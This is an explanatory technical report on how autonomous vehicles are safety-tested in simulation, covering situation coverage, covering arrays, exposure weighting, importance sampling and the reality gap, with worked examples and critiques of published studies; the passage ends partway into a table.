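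The method needs an earlier system that people used in much the same way. Old chat logs contain few requests for things that chatbots couldn't yet do, such as running a company's accounts for a week. Like other replays, they also can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model's reply.

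## Measuring which situations have been tested

A developer who can't list every situation a system will meet can still list some and record which ones the tests included. The simplest measures are figures developers already collect, such as how many lines of code the tests ran and how many miles the simulated car drove, but neither figure describes the car's surroundings.

### What code and miles leave out

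*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. If a car's software has code for dry, wet and icy roads but none for snow, tests on those three kinds of road can reach 100% code coverage without revealing the gap. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) illustrates this with a delivery robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up. The robot adjusts its driving for grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and it slides towards a crowd of children.

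Tests based on written requirements would also miss the snow if nobody had written a requirement for it. Testers and programmers may even share the same wrong assumption, so that the tests miss the fault it causes in the program. Alexander and colleagues think that listing the surroundings makes this less likely. A tester who has to list ground types may well think of snow without knowing anything about the code.

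Testers can't say what percentage of all possible kilometres a car has driven, because there is no maximum (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*). They also can't say what percentage of failures they have found, because nobody knows the total. Mileage also ignores variety, since a million simulated miles on an empty motorway count as much as a million in busy town centres. NIST (2022), the US government's standards institute, calls statistical and code-based measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems in assuring autonomous systems.

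To express the share of situations tested as a percentage, a tester has to divide the system's surroundings into a finite number of categories. That number must also be small enough for tests to reach 100% in practice, so each possible road map can't have its own category.

### Ticking boxes at a junction

*Situation coverage* is the share of situation categories that the tests have included. In their main example, Alexander and colleagues simplify junctions by aligning each road with the nearest of the four compass directions. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which gives 2^4 = 16 patterns, or 15 without the one that has no roads. These 15 shapes range from a dead end to a crossroads.

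They then choose four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If the system under test has to meet each kind at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover. A weaker rule would require each shape once and each road user once. That makes only 15 + 4 = 19 requirements, but a car could meet them all without ever encountering a cyclist at a crossroads.

The tester also has to decide when a situation counts as tested. The looser rule requires only that the map contain the relevant features, such as a lorry and a crossroads. This is easy to check before a run, but the car may never go near either. A stricter rule requires the car to reach the crossroads and have to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule involving the lorry. This is better evidence, but someone has to write software that detects such encounters, and the tester can't always predict which runs will produce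 them.

Ticking a box relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that the system behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout the box. In their example of the assumption failing, a car turning at the same moment as a lorry may hit it, because the lorry takes longer to clear the junction and its rear swings out. This happens only if both vehicles arrive from particular directions at a particular time, so a tester could tick all 60 boxes without seeing the collision. Alexander and colleagues suggest testing each box several times, perhaps ten, with random variations.

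### Whether situation coverage finds more faults

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compared situation coverage with choosing situations at random. Tahir and Alexander built a simple self-driving car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had one camera and braked when its image-recognition software detected another car close ahead.

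Tahir and Alexander listed twelve ways in which the paths of two cars can cross at a T-junction, and eight conditions, such as fog, rain, standing water and road friction, with six levels each. These make 12 × 6^8, or about 20 million, combinations, far too many to cover in the 100 runs of each experiment. Their program therefore balanced the types of crossing and the levels of each condition separately, by counting how often it had used each one and favouring those it had used least.

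They ran the tests with the car's normal software, then introduced three faults one at a time:

| Fault | Crashes in 100 random tests | Crashes in 100 coverage-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Ignores a car unless 95% sure of it | 69 | 58 |
| Ignores a car outside the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Brakes only when extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced slightly more crashes with every fault. Even the largest difference, 69 against 58, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good. Both methods revealed all three faults, in that crashes rose above 30 each time.

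Tahir and Alexander instead value coverage because it spreads the tests evenly, which gives them more confidence in the crash rate measured for each type of crossing. But 100 runs spread over twelve types leave only about eight per type. If the car crashes in two of those eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate is 3% to 65%.

The even spread across conditions was more useful. Crashes became more common as standing water increased, which Tahir and Alexander attribute to noise in the camera images, but they were no more common on slippery roads. This car may have crashed mainly because it failed to detect the other vehicle, rather than because it couldn't stop in time.

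In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Tahir and Alexander found that situation coverage had "a very slight advantage" over random testing. Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that the faults in that experiment were too easy to find, so in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* they repeated the tests with subtler ones. For example, one fault had raised how sure the software must be that it has detected a car from the normal 70% to 95%, and the subtler version raised it only to 80%. Proma and Alexander expected situation coverage to do better, but random testing revealed more failures.

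These results count against the claim that situation coverage finds faults faster, but random testing left little room for improvement in these experiments. A random generator that picks all twelve types of crossing equally often will miss a type in only about 1 of every 500 sets of 100 tests. The seeded faults also affected how the car detected other vehicles in general, so almost any type of crossing could reveal them. Coverage should help more when a fault appears only in a situation that the generator rarely produces, but neither pair of researchers seeded a fault of that kind. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 random tests has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100.

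*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) extends the method beyond cars, using it to generate varied tests for a drone in a mine, and adds monitoring that detects safety violations during the flight.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Two short lists combine into a manageable 60 boxes, but 20 factors with five values each have 95 trillion combinations. NIST's approach, *combinatorial testing*, covers every combination of values for every small group of factors. A set of tests that includes every combination of values for every pair of factors is a *covering array* of strength 2.

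Twenty factors form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each factor has five values, so each pair can take 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, which makes 190 × 25 = 4,750 combinations to cover. A single test sets all twenty factors and therefore covers 190 combinations, one for each pair. Even if no two tests covered the same combination, the tester would need 4,750 / 190 = 25 tests.

For up to six factors, 25 tests are enough. To construct them, number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, and let i and j each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 tests. In each test, set the six factors to

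i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j, i + 4j,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The values of any two factors are then enough to work out i and j, so each of their 25 combinations appears in exactly one test. *Mixed covering array construction by column expansion* gives the optimal size of an array of strength 2 as the product of two factors' numbers of values, which here is 5 × 5 = 25.

Twenty factors need more tests, but using the same array twice is enough. Each factor gets a label of two column numbers. A factor labeled (1, 4), for example, follows column 1 in the first 25 tests and column 4 in the next 25. Six columns give 36 possible labels, enough for each factor to have its own. Any two labels differ in at least one position, so in at least one half of the tests the two factors follow different columns and go through all 25 combinations.

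Fifty tests cover all 4,750 combinations. At one simulated minute each, they take less than an hour on a single computer. A smaller array may exist, because in most cases nobody knows the minimum size, according to NIST.

On average, fifty random tests would cover about 87% of the combinations and miss about 620. It would take about 280 random tests to have a 95% chance of missing none.

The same idea extends to larger groups of factors. Twenty factors with five values each have 142,500 three-way combinations, and each test covers 1,140 of them, so covering them all takes at least 125 tests. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 6,015 tests that covers every four-way combination of twenty factors with six values each, whereas testing every full combination would take 3.7 quadrillion tests. The 6,015 tests would take just over four days on one simulator running at normal speed.

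### Whether failures involve only a few factors

These savings help only if a few factors are enough to cause a failure. The fifty-test array is certain to include the combination of values behind any failure that depends on two factors. Of the 125 combinations of values for any three factors, it can include at most 50, or 40%. For any five factors, it can include at most 50 of 3,125, or 1.6%.

JMP, a statistical software company, tells its users that most failures result from "the interaction of a small number of components", citing experience but no figures. Kuhn (2019), in *Interaction Explosion*, writes that nearly all industrial accidents involve several interacting factors, and that accidents with autonomous vehicles follow the same pattern. The two statements are compatible if "several" means three or four, but neither source gives the number of factors a tester should cover for a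 driverless car.

Accident investigations may also overstate how many conditions must combine to trigger a software error. A crash might require rain, a hedge, a fast van and an inattentive van driver, while the software error behind it requires only the rain and the hedge. A tester could then find the error by testing pairs of conditions, even though the accident had four causes.

The assumption is much less reliable for image-recognition software, which can respond to small changes in an image that no list of factors captures. Pairwise tests take little enough effort to be worth running on any autonomous system, but passing them is weak evidence that no failures remain.

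### Checking the list against recorded driving

In both methods described so far, someone defines the categories and the tester then fills them. De Gelder and colleagues use recorded driving to check the categories themselves. They ask whether the recorded scenarios cover the ODD, and whether the scenario categories cover everything in the recordings.

For the ODD, they sort scenarios into categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N(l, c) is the number of recorded scenarios in category c with tag l, and the tester wants n examples of each combination, then

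tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The sum runs over all tags and categories. Taking the smaller of n and N(l, c) prevents common scenarios from making up for rare ones. If the tester wants ten examples, a combination with 5,000 of them counts as ten, and one with four counts as four.

To check the categories against the recordings, de Gelder and colleagues use three more measures:

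- Time coverage = moments that fall within at least one scenario / all recorded moments.
- Actor coverage = nearby vehicles that play a part in at least one scenario / all nearby vehicles.
- Actor-over-time coverage = the average, over all nearby vehicles, of (moments when the vehicle is nearby and part of a scenario / moments when it is nearby).

De Gelder and colleagues tried these on HighD, drone footage from six places on German motorways that contains more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, which gave 109,986 short recordings. They used ten scenario categories and 18 tags.

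Each of the 180 combinations had at least ten examples, so tag coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, the counts give an average of 96.6%, but some combinations were rare. Only 13 recordings showed a car merging into an occupied lane while a vehicle near it changed lane to the left. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the 100% figure doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness, even if the ODD includes them.

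Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, the car had no other vehicles around it or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise time coverage to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a tester could also reach 100% with two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", which don't describe what other vehicles did.

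Actor coverage is harder to inflate in this way, and it also shows what the categories leave out. The ten categories covered every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but not every vehicle within 15 metres, because the second vehicle ahead can be that close in a traffic jam and no category included it. Including vehicles behind the car lowered coverage further, because only one category allowed for a vehicle that stayed behind throughout. A developer concerned about rear-end collisions would know from this which categories to add.

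All four figures describe a database, not the tests of any particular car. They can also be too high if the software that sorts the recordings detects scenarios that never took place. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how far an ODD covers the target operational domain, the conditions a car will actually meet.

### Simulators that invent their own scenes

Some newer simulators use a learned model to generate scenes from a written request and to change them as the car acts. A tester may request a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with no pedestrians. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep three records. *Requested coverage* lists the conditions the tester asked for. The other two are percentages of that list:

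realised coverage = requested conditions that appeared / requested conditions

valid realised coverage = requested conditions that appeared in valid runs / requested conditions.

A run is valid if it is plausible, doesn't duplicate an earlier one and doesn't result from a simulator error, such as a car braking because a road on the map is disconnected. Suppose a tester requests 20 conditions and 16 appear, but four of those appear only in runs that are invalid because of simulator errors. Realised coverage is 80% (16 of 20), and valid realised coverage is 60% (12 of 20).

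Cui and colleagues sent 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator of this kind. They used two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, runs of 5 and 7.5 seconds, and six scene descriptions, including rain at dusk and cyclists in fog at dawn. DriveArena completed 304 of the runs, and the other 56 were partial. It completed 58 of the 90 longer runs with UniAD. In one group of 15 requests, UniAD never responded, so those runs contain no evidence about how it drives. The 304 completed runs are complete recordings, which Cui and colleagues don't present as evidence that the images were realistic.

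The researchers tested the validity check on 1,219 alarming events, such as collisions and hard braking, from another simulator, and classed 690 of them (57%) as simulator errors. They then compared several rules for selecting 100 events as test evidence, including their own, which rewards risk, realism and new coverage, and penalises repetition and simulator errors.

| Rule for selecting 100 events | Coverage | Valid failures | Simulator errors or invalid events |
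|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Most realistic | 15% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

If a tester had selected events for coverage alone, more than half of them would have revealed nothing about the car. WM-Cov selected none of these events and lost little coverage, but its selection rule already penalises events labelled as simulator errors. The comparison therefore shows that known errors can be removed with little loss of coverage, but it doesn't show that WM-Cov can recognise unlabelled errors.

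The labels are therefore crucial, but they were only partly reliable. When Cui and colleagues reviewed a sample of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most disagreements were about what counts as a duplicate and none were about which events were simulator errors, though Cui and colleagues did the review themselves.

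They also propose that testers stop when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate has become precise enough. WM-Cov reached this point after 66 runs on a collection of events they had built to imitate the output of such simulators. A failure that happens once in 1,000 independent runs would be absent from 66 of them 94% of the time, so meeting these conditions can show that further runs have become less productive, but not that the car is safe.

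### A failure inside a covered category

With any of these measures, 100% coverage means that the tests covered everything on a list that somebody chose. Suppose a tester at the wet junction divides roads into dry and wet, and van speeds into 20 to 35 km/h and 35 to 50 km/h, which gives four cells. The tester runs one test in each cell, with the van at the midpoint of the speed range (27.5 or 42.5 km/h), and the car gives way every time. Coverage is 100% for both single factors and pairs, with no failures.

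Suppose that on a wet road the car fails whenever the van is travelling between 38 and 41 km/h, because a hedge then hides the van until the car is too close to stop. That band is a fifth of one cell. If a fifth of encounters happen on wet roads, half of the vans are in the faster group, and speeds within that group are evenly spread, the car fails in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2% of its encounters with vans.

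Choosing speeds at random within each cell would help, since ten such tests in the wet, faster cell would have an 89% chance of finding this failure. But if the dangerous band covered only 1% of the cell, ten tests would have less than a 10% chance, and the tester doesn't know in advance how wide the band is. It is an assumption that the software behaves the same way throughout a cell, and Li, Sifakis and colleagues found in experiments that most of the autopilots they tested violated similar assumptions.

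Alexander and colleagues accept that measuring coverage isn't enough on its own. They want a theory that explains why a particular set of categories is a good one, based for instance on what has caused trouble for similar systems. They also argue that nobody can avoid the problem by refusing to measure coverage, because anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it includes enough situations. An explicit list at least lets other people check whether a situation, such as snow, is missing. They compare this kind of coverage with code coverage in aviation, where regulators require a detailed form of it. Alexander and colleagues call the justification for that measure "extremely flimsy", but accept the measure as one part of a larger safety effort.

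Testers can also improve a list after incidents. If the car hits a van at the hedge, an investigator may conclude that the crash happened because the van was visible only briefly. The tester can then add the time the van was visible as a factor with three values: under one second, one to three seconds, and over three seconds. This is better than dividing the van's speed into smaller steps, because the new factor also applies at junctions where a parked lorry blocks the view and the dangerous speed is different.

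The four cells become twelve, and the original four tests fill at most four of them. Coverage falls from 100% to 33% or less, although the car hasn't changed. So a developer's coverage figures from different years can be compared only if the list stayed the same. A developer who wants to keep a high percentage also has a reason not to improve the list.

Adding factors needn't require many more tests. The fifty-test array has 36 labels and uses only 20, so a developer could add up to 16 more five-valued factors and still cover every pair with fifty tests.

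The number of kinds of failure limits this kind of improvement, because each kind has to happen and be understood before it can be added to the list. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of driving would probably add all of them to the list, but in his world with 100,000 kinds, about 99% would still be missing.

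## Matching how often situations occur

Coverage counts a dry junction and a flooded one equally, even if the car meets the dry one every minute and the flooded one once a decade. To calculate a failure rate, a tester also has to know the *exposure*, or how often the system meets each kind of situation in real operation.

### Estimating exposure

Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by de Gelder and colleagues that uses exposure directly. The tester lists the scenarios in the ODD, estimates how many times an hour the car will meet each one, simulates how often the car fails in it, and multiplies the two numbers. If a car meets six vans with the right of way every hour and fails to give way to 2 in 10,000 of them, it will fail 0.0012 times an hour, or about once in 830 hours. The tester can get the failure rate from a simulator, but has to get the number of vans an hour from observations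 of real traffic.

Testers can draw on four main kinds of data, each with its own bias:

| Source | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Driving records | Events around particular cars | Covers only the routes, hours and drivers in the collection |
| Weather archives | Conditions at a weather station | Counts hours rather than journeys, and can miss a local shower |
| Traffic counts | Vehicles passing a counter | Favours roads busy enough to have a counter, and omits most manoeuvres |
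| Accident data | Crashes that somebody reported | Over-represents dangerous situations, and omits many minor crashes |

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cut-ins, in which another driver changes lane just ahead of the car. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of driving records and calculated how often each combination of gap and relative speed occurred. How typical these cut-ins are depends on where the recording cars drove and which recordings the dataset's makers kept. Rare kinds of cut-in are likely to be missing.

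Weather archives record how many hours it rains, but the share of trips made in rain can differ between types of vehicle. Suppose that it rains for 10% of the hours in a year. If traffic falls by a fifth when it rains, only 8.2% of journeys take place in the rain. But people who would otherwise walk may call a taxi, and if rain increases taxi trips by 30%, a driverless taxi will make 12.6% of its trips in the rain.

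Accident data can be a much less accurate guide to how often situations occur. If 30% of crashes but only 10% of driving happens in rain, a tester who set the amount of rain from crash figures would include three times as much as in real driving. These data are more useful for checking whether a simulation produces a realistic number of crashes.

The way a car drives also affects how often it encounters a situation, as Betschinske and colleagues point out. If an automated car keeps a longer gap than human drivers do, more people may cut in ahead of it, so records of human driving would underestimate how often it faces cut-ins. Records also become less useful as they age, because traffic changes.

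### Comparing the tests with the road

After estimating the real frequencies, the tester compares them with the frequencies in the tests. The shares below come from an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, reduced here to two road types and two kinds of weather, with "adverse" meaning bad weather. The failure rates are invented.

| Situation | Real share, p | Test share, q | Failures per 1,000 runs | Weight, p/q |
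|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0.45 | 0.365 | 0.1 | 1.23 |
| Adverse motorway | 0.15 | 0.170 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Clear urban | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Adverse urban | 0.15 | 0.212 | 5 | 0.71 |

(The test shares add up to 0.999 because of rounding.)

The total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two columns of shares, is

½ × (0.085 + 0.020 + 0.002 + 0.062) ≈ 0.085.

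Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If m(x) is the average of p(x) and q(x), and ln is the natural logarithm, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] + ½ Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/m(x)].

It measures how much a single situation, picked at random from either the road or the tests, reveals about which of the two it came from. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when the road and the tests have no situations in common. Here it is about 0.0052.

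The two measures respond differently to rare situations. If a situation's share is one percentage point too low in the tests, this adds 0.005 to the total variation distance, whether the share falls from 50% in reality to 49% in the tests or from 1% to zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence increases by nearly 140 times as much in the second case, so it reveals the omission of a rare situation more clearly. Even so, omitting a situation that accounts for one in 100,000 real situations adds only 0.0000035 to the divergence.

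Neither measure takes failures into account. In this example, the tests produce 1.39 failures per 1,000 runs, while the real rate is 1.07. The tests exaggerate the rate by 30% because they contain too much bad weather in towns, where the car fails most. As in the rainy town, weighting the test results by p/q recovers the correct rate:

0.45 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.07.

The total variation distance doesn't show whether the tests were too hard or too easy. If the test shares had differed from the real ones by the same amounts in the opposite direction, the distance would still be 0.085, but the tests would have produced only 0.75 failures per 1,000.

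If adverse urban driving actually makes up 20% of operation instead of the estimated 15%, and clear motorway driving 40% instead of 45%, the true failure rate is about 1.32, but the weights in the table still give 1.07.

Combining sources can introduce a similar error. A traffic count might show that 60% of driving is on motorways and 40% in towns, and a weather archive might show that 30% is in bad weather. If the tester assumes the two are unrelated, the share of urban driving in bad weather is calculated as 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. In the table it is 15%, because bad weather is more common in towns. The estimated failure rate would then be 0.96, about 10% too low. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend modelling such relationships, or at least checking how much the result changes if they exist.

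### The Warwick method

Exposure estimates often rest on few observations, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the distance between test and road exposure as a range instead of a single number.

Their method starts with a *prior*, the tester's best guess at the real shares before seeing any data. The guess can come from experts, traffic surveys or weather archives, and a tester who knows nothing can give every situation an equal share. The tester also chooses a strength, n₀, which treats the guess as if it were worth that many observations. The method then combines the guess with real observations:

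estimated share = (n₀ × guessed share + k) / (n₀ + n),

where n is the number of real observations and k is the number that fall into the category in question. This is the average of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible set of shares that add up to 1.

Suppose the real shares in the table are only a guess, and the tester has observed 40 real situations, of which 14 were clear motorway, 6 adverse motorway, 12 clear urban and 8 adverse urban. If the guess has a strength of 5, the estimated share of adverse urban driving is (5 × 0.15 + 8) / 45 = 19.4%. With a strength of 20, it is 18.3%. The tester may not know how much to trust the guess, so the method calculates the total variation distance at both strengths, which gives an interval from 0.042 to 0.049.

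An interval shows uncertainty that a single figure hides, but this one is too narrow. It covers only the uncertainty about how much weight the guess deserves and omits the far larger uncertainty from having only 40 observations. If 8 out of 40 situations are adverse urban, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 35%. The Dirichlet distribution captures this uncertainty, but the distances in the Warwick example use only its average. The method also allows the tester to vary the guess itself, which the example doesn't do.

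### What the Warwick example measures

In their example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, giving 32 combinations. They generated 1,600 test scenarios and deliberately favoured difficult conditions, for instance by multiplying the weight of bad weather by 1.4 and that of urban roads by 1.3. They reported total variation distances of 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045 for prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20, and concluded that the tests were highly representative.

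The distances the paper reports are surprisingly small, since its tests were designed to differ from the road. Recalculating from the probabilities it lists gives a distance of about 0.106 between its guess at real conditions and the tests, more than 20 times the largest distance it reports.

One possible explanation is that they updated their estimate of the real world using the tests themselves. The example describes the real-world estimate as based on limited operational samples, but the only counts it defines are those of the 1,600 test scenarios. If those counts took the place of real observations, the estimated share of each combination would be

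(n₀ × guessed share + 1,600 × test share) / (n₀ + 1,600).

The distance between this estimate and the tests is then n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) times the distance between the guess and the tests. It should therefore almost double whenever the strength doubles, and dividing each reported distance by this fraction should always give the same number:

| Prior strength, n₀ | n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) | Reported distance | Reported distance / fraction |
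|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00312 | 0.00114 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00621 | 0.00227 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.01235 | 0.00452 | 0.366 |

Separate observations from real roads would probably not produce this pattern. As the prior became weaker, the distance would approach the difference between those observations and the tests, which would be close to zero only if both contained situations in almost the same proportions.

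This is an inference, and two details don't fit it. The last column should equal the distance between the guess and the tests. Calculated from the listed probabilities, that distance is 0.106, not 0.366. For a strength of 15, the pattern predicts a distance of 0.0034, but the paper gives 0.0031. The calculations may have used a different prior from the one in the paper, or they may contain a separate error.

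If the inference is right, the tiny distances show only that a guess worth 20 observations hardly changes an estimate based on 1,600, and do not measure how closely the tests resemble real roads. The method would still be sound if the tester used separate real-world counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that tests and exposure estimates often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases common to both, and they plan to address this in future work.

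### Testing dangerous cases more often

Tests that match real frequencies exactly are a slow way to measure rare failures. Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 10,000 junctions that a car crosses, and the car crashes in half of these cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is 0.00005 per junction. If simulated drivers run red lights as rarely as real ones, the tester needs about 2 million simulated crossings to measure this rate with a standard error of 10%.

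If the tester makes somebody run the light in half of the runs, 300 runs are enough. About 75 of them will end in a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is 75 × 0.0002 / 300 = 0.00005, as before.

This is importance sampling. If the tester draws n situations from the test distribution q, the formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × yᵢ,

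where xᵢ is the situation in run i, and yᵢ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. On average, each kind of situation contributes q × (p/q) × f = p × f, exactly what it contributes to the real failure rate. The q cancels only if it is above zero, so the tests must have some chance of producing every situation that the system could both meet and fail in. The tester can safely leave out situations in which failure is impossible, such as those in which the system is certain to be switched off.

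Testers can greatly reduce the number of runs only if they know quite precisely which situations are dangerous. In the four-row example, ordinary sampling needs about 93,000 runs for a standard error of 10%. Even the best choice of test shares only reduces this to about 56,000, because 995 out of 1,000 runs in the most dangerous row still end safely. The red-light example needs so few runs because the tester knows what leads to a crash.

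A tester who is wrong about this can get very unstable estimates. Suppose a situation makes up 1% of real driving but only 0.001% of the tests, so its weight is 1,000. If the car fails in a tenth of these situations, they add 1 failure per 1,000 to the real rate. In 99% of test campaigns with 10,000 runs, the tester would see no such failure and would miss this contribution. In nearly all the others, a single failure would add 100 per 1,000 to the estimate. The average over many campaigns would be correct, but the tester usually runs only one.

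Betschinske and colleagues say the main difficulty is choosing the test distribution, particularly when a situation has many parameters. Developers could in principle use the same approach on real roads, by driving routes where trouble is more common and weighting the results, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had done this. They also warn that failures may coincide with a route without being caused by it.

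Researchers can use near misses to estimate how often rare crashes occur without using weights. They measure how close cars come to colliding in ordinary driving, fit a statistical curve to the closest encounters and extend it to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which these estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting crashes. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and the near misses still have to come from representative driving.

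### Searching for failures without measuring their frequency

Some methods find dangerous situations quickly but don't estimate how often they occur. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested software that plans a car's path on a straight two-lane highway with traffic ahead. A statistical model predicted how dangerous untried combinations of parameters would be, and the program simulated a promising one, updated the model and repeated. This method found groups of failures using a tenth to a hundredth of the simulations needed to try every combination on a grid.

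The program chose each test based on earlier results instead of drawing tests from a fixed distribution q. The share of failures among these runs is therefore not a failure rate, and there is no ready-made weight p/q to correct the total. But a tester could use such a search to find the dangerous regions, then design a distribution that samples them more often.

Liu and colleagues' tests show that an unweighted share can be misleading. They tested Autoware.Universe, openly available driving software, on 14 basic skills and chose more of the difficult cases. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, the simulated car had a collision in 79% of runs. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean the car would hit 79% of such pedestrians in real traffic, where most crossings are easier to handle.

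### Accelerated tests in simulated traffic

To measure a crash rate over whole journeys, testers must decide what every surrounding driver does from moment to moment. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used machine learning to train simulated drivers to challenge an automated car more often than real drivers would, then weighted the results to correct for the difference. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller testing programme that a team including Feng has since built on this approach.

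One method starts with a model of ordinary traffic. Its simulated drivers usually behave as people do in recorded driving, but occasionally ignore one of the six nearest vehicles, which can lead to a crash. The method then adjusts the probabilities of these errors until the simulated crashes match accident statistics.

In the accelerated version, the program multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre a nearby driver could make next by the estimated chance that it will cause a crash, then adds up the results for each driver. The driver with the highest total becomes the challenger and makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than usual, while everyone else drives normally.

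The estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of a human driver, because the testers don't know how the automated car's software works. The model may therefore rate a manoeuvre as harmless when it would confuse the automated car. Liu and colleagues mix some ordinary behaviour into the challenger's choices, which reduces the effect of such mistakes and helps meet the requirement that no relevant situation has a probability of zero.

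The weight of each run is the product of the ratios of natural to test probabilities at every time step, which can become very large. If a driver makes 100 choices in a run, and each is 0.9 times as likely in the test as in real traffic, the weight is about 38,000. Changing only one driver's behaviour, and only when a crash is possible, limits this problem because all the other ratios equal 1.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Autoware.Universe in a simulation of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan with traffic lights and roundabouts. Their model of ordinary traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's accident data. The method tunes the drivers' errors to accident statistics, so this agreement isn't independent evidence that the model is accurate. The researchers had no real data to check the simulated traffic's density, speeds or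 waiting times at lights against.

Liu and colleagues then ran about 3,500 laps of a route in the accelerated version, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. After weighting, the estimated crash rate for Autoware.Universe was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed faults that didn't involve a crash. In one, the car got stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged into its path, but only if the two were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

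A crash rate this high is fairly easy to measure. At one crash every 332 miles, even unaccelerated simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as an average human driver would need about 33 million miles to crash 100 times. The experiment doesn't show how stable the weighted estimate would be for such a car.

The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates are correct on average, but only for ordinary traffic as simulated. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, every red-light crash will get half the weight it should, and more runs won't correct the error.

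### Situations missing from the tests

All the laps at the simulated Mcity took place in daylight, in sunny or cloudy weather. A tester could give the cloudy laps more weight to represent a cloudier city, but weighting can't provide evidence about rain, because if q is zero for a situation, there are no results to weight.

In the four-row example, the reweighted failure rate was 1.07 per 1,000. Suppose flooded streets, which the simulator can't produce, make up another 0.1% of real driving, and the car fails in half of them. The real failure rate is then 1.57 per 1,000, but the reweighted tests still give 1.07.

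The weights give little sign that the simulator is missing a situation. They should average 1 if the tests can produce every situation the system meets. If the tester lists floods as 0.1% of real situations but the simulator can't produce them, the average falls to 0.999, which is easy to mistake for random variation. If the list omits floods too, the average stays at 1.

The tester can instead allow for situations that the simulator can't produce by assuming that the car fails in all of them. If these situations make up 3% of real operation, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.07 to about 31 per 1,000. The increase stays within 0.1 per 1,000 only if the missing situations make up at most one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent observations of real operation, none showing a situation that the simulator couldn't produce.

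## Whether a simulated situation behaves like the real one

A tester who knows exactly how often it rains will still calculate the wrong failure rate if simulated rain doesn't affect the car as real rain does. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the corresponding real one. It can start as a small error in the simulated scene, which can grow, shrink or disappear before it affects the braking.

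### From the scene to the brakes

In an invented example, a driverless car travels at 40 km/h towards a van stalled across a wet junction. The car relies on a laser scanner, and its software reports the van once 100 laser points land on it. The beams fan out at fixed angles, so the number of points that land on the van falls with the square of the distance. Real rain removes 30% of the points, but the simulator omits this effect.

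| Stage | In simulation | On the real road |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: laser points on the van at 20 m | 100 | 70 |
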